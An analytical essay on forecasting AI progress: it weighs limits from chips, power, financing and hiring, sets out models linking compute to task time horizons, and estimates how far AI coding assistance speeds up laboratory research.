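In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected two things to limit AI chip production through 2027: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Dean assumed that manufacturers would double their output of both each year but lose some of the gain as manufacturing got harder, leaving 1.65-fold yearly growth. Multiplying this by a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency gives 2.2-fold yearly growth in the computing power the industry produces.

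Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, after 2027. AI chips took at most 3% of the leading factories' advanced production in 2023, so for several years chip designers could take capacity from other products. Once that option ran out, Dean expected growth in chip production to slow to 1.25 times a year. With the same efficiency gains, the computing power produced would then grow only 1.7 times a year.

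These limits constrained growth less in 2025 than Dean expected. He forecast that the computing power of newly made chips would grow by a factor of 2.2 that year, and Epoch AI later estimated 2.7. Manufacturers can expand faster when prices are high, so a projected shortage is likely to slow growth but doesn't set a fixed limit on it.

Power takes longer to add. If OpenAI's data centres kept tripling their power capacity every year, they would need about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027, 51 at the end of 2028 and 154 at the end of 2029. That last figure is more than a tenth of the roughly 1,350 gigawatts that Dean projected for total American generating capacity in 2027. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that permits, lawsuits and supply-chain problems could delay power connections, according to a Fortune report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing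 capacity*.

Regulators and companies are trying to shorten the wait for power. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to add generating capacity and to use less power at peak times. It has also reportedly committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators.

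### Financing and hiring

Anthropic rents most of its compute, so other companies have to borrow the money to build it. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Lenders finance such projects largely because the company has promised to pay.

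Lenders increasingly want more than an AI company's promise to pay. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, a group of banks and investors will fund a new company to buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, which could cost it about $43 billion. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

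Smaller suppliers are under more strain. Patience points out that the unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yield around 15%, and that Nvidia has become more selective about backing such firms. Lambda has missed a lease deadline. Losing both the disputed Lambda contract and the Nscale deal would remove about $80 billion of Anthropic's planned capacity. That is less than a tenth of its commitments, so the loss would delay growth without reversing it.

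The larger financial risk is that customers stop increasing their spending. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, enough to support compute growing at past rates, but after another slowdown of the same size, revenue would grow too slowly to do so. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) describes growing concern among investors about capital spending and weak demand, although they still valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

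Money is a smaller obstacle to hiring than to buying compute. Anthropic's personnel cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its compute bill. The supply of researchers is harder to expand, because they need years of training. If Anthropic's staff kept growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, its 5,300 employees would become about 104,000 in three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind together had perhaps 16,400 staff in 2025, and would have about 230,000 in 2030 if their combined staff grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

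A laboratory can keep growing for a while by recruiting from universities and rivals, just as it can take a larger share of the world's chips, but hiring from rivals doesn't increase the industry's total headcount. Nobody knows how large the pool of suitable people is, or how far a company can lower its standards before new staff stop helping.

The effect of a hiring limit depends on the weight of labour in research effort. Suppose experiment compute grows 3.3 times a year and staff 1.6 times, and then hiring stops. The growth rate of effort falls by about 16% if labour has a third of the weight, and by about 45% if it has two-thirds.

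### Spending a larger share on experiments

A laboratory can also increase its experiment compute by shifting compute from other uses. The growth rate of experiment compute equals the growth rate of total compute plus the growth rate of the share used for experiments. That share can't exceed 100%, so its growth rate must eventually fall to zero.

Dean's forecast for a leading AI company illustrates how large the temporary boost could be. The last column is his figure for total compute, in H100 equivalents, multiplied by the share he assigns to research experiments.

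| Period | Company's compute | Share for experiments | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 4% | 10,000 |
| 2025 | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 |
| 2026 | 4 million | 6% | 240,000 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 7 million | 14% | 980,000 |
| Last quarter of 2027 | 15 million | 35% | 5.25 million |

During 2027 the company's total compute roughly doubles, but its experiment compute rises more than fivefold. Dean reasons that AI systems will by then do much of the research work, making experiments the scarce input. If experiments' share of compute then stays at 35%, experiment compute grows only as fast as total compute. Even a company that gave up training and serving customers altogether could get only 2.9 times as much experiment compute from the same total.

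Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess, and his starting share looks too low for experiment compute in the broad sense. He counts synthetic data separately and assigns 40% of all 2024 compute to training runs, far more than Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs of released models. On Epoch AI's figures, about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to development other than final runs. That share was probably a little under half in 2025, because serving users took up more of the total.

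OpenAI therefore has less room than Dean's company to expand experiments by taking compute from other uses. It could roughly double its experiment compute by stopping all other uses, but that equals only about seven months of growth at 3.3 times a year. Experiments' share of OpenAI's total compute fell in 2025, so experiment compute was growing more slowly than total compute.

### What a slowdown would do to AI capabilities

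Whitfill and colleagues have published the most explicit forecast of how a compute slowdown would affect capabilities. In their main model, time horizon depends only on effective compute. The model leaves out both human and AI labour, so it rules out by assumption the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

If training and experiment compute both grow in step with total development compute, then

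growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of development compute

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and r is the returns to research. The 1 stands for the direct effect of more training compute, and r for the effect of better software. As long as γ and r stay constant, halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth.

Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ is constant because time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family used nearly the same training methods at every size, so differences in performance should come almost entirely from compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same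 slope for both families.

Most of these time horizons are estimates based on scores from other benchmarks. Llama was also tested directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually tests models. With a separate baseline for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The line flattened slightly for the largest models.

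Part of the flattening may come from Meta's use of the same body of text to train every size of Llama, which gave the larger models less data per parameter. In the models behind METR's historical trend, that ratio has probably stayed closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training performance. The single slope then accounted for 95% of the variation, with γ at about 0.45. At that value, a tenfold increase in effective compute would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8.

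An r of 0.95 fits the historical record fairly well. With development compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles every eight months, close to the observed seven. But the test covers only two families of models, and none of those models can do tasks anywhere near a month long. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

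The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Growth in these projections slows from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that FLOP per dollar would improve as fast as it had since 2018.

| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|---|
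| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, with diminishing returns to compute | 50% | 7 years |

A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive a year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would arrive four years late. AI systems reach a given time horizon at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

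The last row assumes that the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, which fits the data slightly better, and re-estimated r to match OpenAI's history. This raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Such a large change from a small bend in the data suggests that the exact dates deserve little confidence.

Adding labour changes the result much less, and compute dominates in every case here. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That estimate gives labour a weight of 0.67, whereas Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI gives that weight to compute. With their weights, and compute growing 4-fold a year before the slowdown, the drop is about 47%. If staff grew 2.3-fold a year and labour had the larger weight, the drop would be about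 39%.

A slowdown in compute might also reduce hiring, since the same investors pay for both. If the growth rates of compute and staff both halved, time-horizon growth would halve.

OpenAI's plans have grown since the paper's projections, but the newer figures mostly concern 2026 and 2027, before the projected slowdown, so they can't yet show whether it will happen. Epoch AI's argument about market share uses different evidence and puts the slowdown at a similar date. If the laboratories' compute growth fell from 4 to 2.2 times a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months under the formula. If growth fell to 3 times a year, the doubling time would be about nine months.

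New time-horizon measurements can test the model sooner, because under its assumptions progress can speed up only if compute growth does. For the doubling time to fall from seven months to four, development compute would have to grow about 8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If horizons doubled every four months without compute growing correspondingly faster, either labour matters more than the main model allows or software improved for some other reason.

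### Pausing on purpose

Laboratories or governments could also slow research deliberately. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make the systems safer. At the company's listing in November, he pledged that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models.

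It is doubtful how far Anthropic would slow down on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a commitment to admit outside evaluators but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its research. Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its disclosed compute commitments rose by $5.5 billion between its two amended filings that month.

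A pause in research need not stop compute from growing. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips, so capacity would keep arriving. The effect on the research stock then depends on what happens when the pause ends. The figures in the table are based on effort growing at 0.77 a year before the pause, with λ at 1, and all research stopping during it. They also assume that effort returns immediately afterwards to the level it would have reached on its old trend, because the laboratory can use the chips and staff it gained during the pause.

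| Length of pause | Stock below trend when the pause ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| 6 months | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 12 months | 54% | 25% | 11% |

The laboratory is six months behind its old trend when the six-month pause ends, two and a half months behind a year later, and about one month behind a year after that. The gap shrinks because new research soon far exceeds what was missed. If chip purchases and hiring also stop during the pause, effort resumes at its old level and the laboratory stays six months behind permanently. A lasting break in the trend therefore requires either a limit on inputs or a long-term shift of chips and people to other work. Amodei has said that Anthropic will need to direct more of its staff towards checking that its systems are safe, which would reduce the labour available for making them more capable.

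The effect of a pause on research stock also depends on which work stops. A laboratory that pauses only its final training runs can use the idle chips for experiments. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's 2024 spending imply that moving all the final-run money to experiments would have raised experiment spending by about 11%. The company would release no new models during the pause, but its research stock would grow slightly faster than before.

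## Will AI systems doing research make the stock grow faster?

Headcount measures research labour well only while people do nearly all the research. Once AI systems write the code and run the experiments, a laboratory's research labour also depends on how many copies of its models it can run and how capable those models are. Both depend on compute and software efficiency, so forecasters can no longer extrapolate research labour as a trend independent of compute.

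Growth also becomes partly circular, because research improves the software and better software supplies more labour. Suppose AI systems do all the labour, and its quantity is proportional to the compute that runs them multiplied by software efficiency. If every use of compute grows at the same rate, the formula compute^(1−α) · labour^α gives a steady growth rate of

growth of effort = growth of compute ÷ (1 − α × r)

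The return to labour is α × r, where α is the weight on labour and r is the returns to research. The table compares the case where AI systems do research with one where human staff grow by a factor of 1.6 a year. In both cases, compute grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and r is 0.95.

| Weight on labour | Growth of effort with human labour | Growth of effort with AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.6 times a year | 5.7 times a year |
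| 0.67 | 2.0 times a year | about 27 times a year |

Effort still grows exponentially in the last column, but faster. If the return to labour reached 1, the threshold described earlier, the growth rate would keep rising.

These figures are for a laboratory that has already replaced all its researchers with AI systems. Forecasters also need to model the earlier years, when AI systems do only some of the work.

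### Automating research task by task

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI's GATE both divide research into many tasks and assume that AI systems take over more of them as effective compute rises. The modeller estimates how much effective compute would be needed to automate every task, using the human brain as a guide, and how much less would be needed to automate the first 20%.

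The share of automated tasks, the compute for running AI workers and the compute for experiments determine research effort. The ideas-production law converts that effort into software efficiency, and multiplying that efficiency by training compute gives a new level of effective compute. More tasks then become automatable, and the calculation repeats. The model therefore calculates research effort instead of taking its trend from the forecaster. GATE also models the wider economy, in which, according to Epoch AI, investment pays for the compute that trains and runs more capable AI.

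Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. Compute and software have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). GATE's median settings give 2034. Neither model's developers claim it describes the period after full automation well.

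### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replaced the comparison with the brain with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons. Its model also separates coding from research taste, which is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

The model first calculates coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. For each task, the model adds human and AI labour, assuming that people move to wherever they are most useful. It then combines the tasks using the constant-elasticity function with an exponent of −2. This gives an elasticity of substitution of one-third, so extra labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another.

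The next quantity is experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute:

throughput = [w · (compute^0.65)^ρ + (1−w) · (coding labour^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent of 0.5 on coding labour represents the losses from working in parallel. Compute also has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65. The default ρ of −0.155 gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which makes labour and compute mild complements.

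The table shows what happens if AI supplies unlimited labour for some coding tasks, people concentrate on the others, and experiment compute stays fixed. The calculation uses the default exponents and, for illustration, equal weights on labour and compute. All values are multiples of the level without AI.

| Share of coding tasks automated | Coding labour | After parallel losses | Experiment throughput |
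|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | about 90 |

Automating half of the coding barely raises throughput, because people still have to do the other half. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Even when every task is automated, the fixed supply of compute keeps throughput finite.

Research taste multiplies throughput to give research effort:

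research effort = research taste × throughput

The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7. AI systems' taste rises as a power of effective compute, and they replace the researchers they surpass. If a laboratory with typical researchers replaced all of them with AI systems as good as the best human, its research effort would rise about 3.4-fold with no extra compute. The laboratory would also get more from each experiment, so a shortage of chips limits the benefits of better taste less than those of faster coding.

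Finally, the ideas-production law converts research effort into higher software efficiency. It has no separate λ because the exponents on labour and compute already allow for crowding.

### Which parts come from data?

The AI Futures Project says only some of the model's values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's measurements set the starting trend in time horizon. For research taste, the modellers looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. A survey of 12 people roughly supports their assumption about how taste varies among human researchers, but it can't show whether the pattern extends to AI systems far better than any human.

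The values for experiment throughput are based on judgements about hypothetical laboratories, such as how much progress would slow with a tenth of the compute. The modellers' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. At the lower end, automating all coding would help less than automating 90% of it does in the table.

The model also divides compute among training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions. This avoids counting the same chips as both experiments and labour, but laboratories change the proportions. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

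METR's simpler model, which forecasts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, does not separate research taste from coding. This avoids some guesses, but it is also why METR does not use the model to forecast how fast progress would be after AI systems surpass human researchers.

### Where the path leaves the exponential

If people did all the work, compute growing 3.3 times a year and coding staff growing 1.6 times a year would at first raise throughput by about 1.7 times a year, assuming the default exponents and equal weights. In the AI Futures Model, this growth rate changes over time because slower growth in chips and hiring lowers it, while automation raises it.

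In the model's median run, AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025, when the model came out. The effect grows as AI systems take over the last coding tasks. Going from 90% to 99% automation doubles throughput in the table, which is equal to about 16 months of growth at 1.7 times a year.

A one-off gain of this kind raises the growth rate of the research stock only temporarily. In the earlier example, halving effort overnight left the stock about 11 months behind its old trend. If AI suddenly doubled effort instead, the stock would end up about 11 months ahead of that trend, growing at its old rate. For the stock to keep growing faster, the contribution from AI has to keep rising.

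The modellers missed this in their earlier forecast for AI 2027. They assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speed-up lasted. Correcting this assumption was one reason their forecast for a "superhuman coder" moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change to the forecast | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI before it masters coding | 2 years |
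| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input | 1 year |
| Other values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

These dates also depend on the assumption that each doubling of time horizon is easier than the last. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, replacing that assumption with a plain exponential moves the forecast for full automation of coding five years later, to 2034. If time horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to in late 2025, a plain exponential gives 2030. In January 2026 the project corrected an error in its comparison with AI 2027. The correction moved the forecast for the superhuman coder slightly later and made the forecast progress after it slightly slower.

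Once AI systems have automated all research, the pace of progress depends on whether their research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With median settings and no help from extra compute or better coding, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. The simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a burst of progress that fades until more chips arrive.

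### Why more code is not proportionally more research

Anthropic has published the most detailed public evidence on how much AI speeds up research. Its *When AI builds itself* tracks the change from staff writing code by hand to coding agents that can edit whole files. The main figure, as summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, is that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the Claude Code agent. Each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

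That does not make research eight times as fast. Kwa (2026) estimates the effect by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI gives no help with anything else:

researcher's output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If output grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. Research also needs compute, so Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55. Research would then be about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

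The first of these steps depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If the two are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code means that code written per hour rose more than eightfold, and researchers have more time for other tasks. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so code per hour rose less than eightfold. For elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2, output rises by a factor of between 2.75 and 2.91.

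The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers with AI access wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which is Kwa's tentative central figure, the increase after correcting for length is 4.4-fold. Output is only 1.8 to 2.1 times as high after also allowing for AI helping less with important code. Researchers may also write programs they would not have bothered with before, such as an elaborate display for a small project. Kwa's best guess is that output is about 2.5 times as high, and he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

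The table applies the simplest version of his method to each quarter. The last row uses the figure from Anthropic's prospectus, more than 45 times.

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher's output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
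| Third of 2026 | 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

From the end of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, this contribution from AI would have added about 0.6 a year to the growth rate of research effort, nearly doubling the 0.77 in the earlier worked example. Wordier code probably explains little of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code when the period began. An increase in low-value code could explain more.

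The last row is much less reliable. It compares code with 2024 alone, and Anthropic may have defined contributors differently. The result also depends much more on the elasticity when the increase is this large. At 45 times the code, elasticities from 0.5 to 2 give anything from 3.7 to 12 times the output, whereas at eight times the code the choice of elasticity barely mattered.

### Other measures of the speed-up

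Anthropic was more cautious. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report from April 2026, it described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall progress, and as mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa's figure of 1.8 is just consistent with this. He estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall research to go twice as fast.

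Staff give higher figures when asked about themselves. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in the same system card, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports can be badly wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with AI tools, and the tools have improved greatly since.

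Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers at points in real AI research projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and that Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In the AI Futures Model, research judgement matters more than coding in the long run, but a higher win rate doesn't measure how much more valuable the better decisions were.

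The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced in Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled work, $600 would pay for four hours of a person's time. The spending suggests that OpenAI finds the help valuable, but it doesn't measure the resulting progress.

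AI systems working alone have done less well. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The test was hard because human contributors had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. If that is right, a new model could produce a burst of improvements that soon runs out, and its first results would overstate its lasting contribution to research effort.

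### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI's contribution would keep progress accelerating with no further growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The feedback is self-sustaining if

r × (effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better software) > 1

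They set r to 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They estimate from the relationship between training compute and index scores that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit increase in its natural logarithm. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the first gave researchers no speed-up and recent models make them four times as productive, each point raises productivity by 9%. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

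That conclusion depends on two uncertain inputs. The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey and is probably too high, especially as a measure of total research effort. But r could be well above 1. The table shows the left-hand side of the condition for different gains over the 16 points, including the two from Kwa's method.

| Gain in research effort | Gain per point | Feedback if r is 1 | Feedback if r is 1.9 |
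|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.07 |
| 2.8 times | 6.5% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 1.8 times | 3.6% | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Only the most generous combination passes the threshold of 1. But these figures average the gain over 16 points, and recent gains may be larger. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each added 17%, which is enough to pass the threshold even if r is 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call this the most uncertain link in the model and describe the calibration as very loose.

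Feedback below 1 still makes the research stock grow faster as long as people and chips keep increasing. If the feedback stays constant, research effort eventually grows 1 ÷ (1 − feedback) times as fast as it would from those inputs alone. That is 1.3 times as fast for a feedback of 0.23 and 2.3 times as fast for 0.56, before counting the extra help from models with larger training runs.

The feedback could also weaken. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, and no improvement to it can cut the original total by more than half. AI may be best at problems with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, and much less useful for designing new kinds of model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause "growth spurts" that end when the parts AI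 can't improve account for most of the compute.

Adding AI workers may bring its own limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the outcome also depends on how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. If that limit does not rise quickly, millions of AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting for the same experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasises how long each round of the feedback loop takes, since a laboratory must develop a better model before that model can help develop the next one. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if this delay shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it could still be faster than exponential if the delay does not shrink that way.

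In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. The survey took place before most of the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic and in AI spending at OpenAI.
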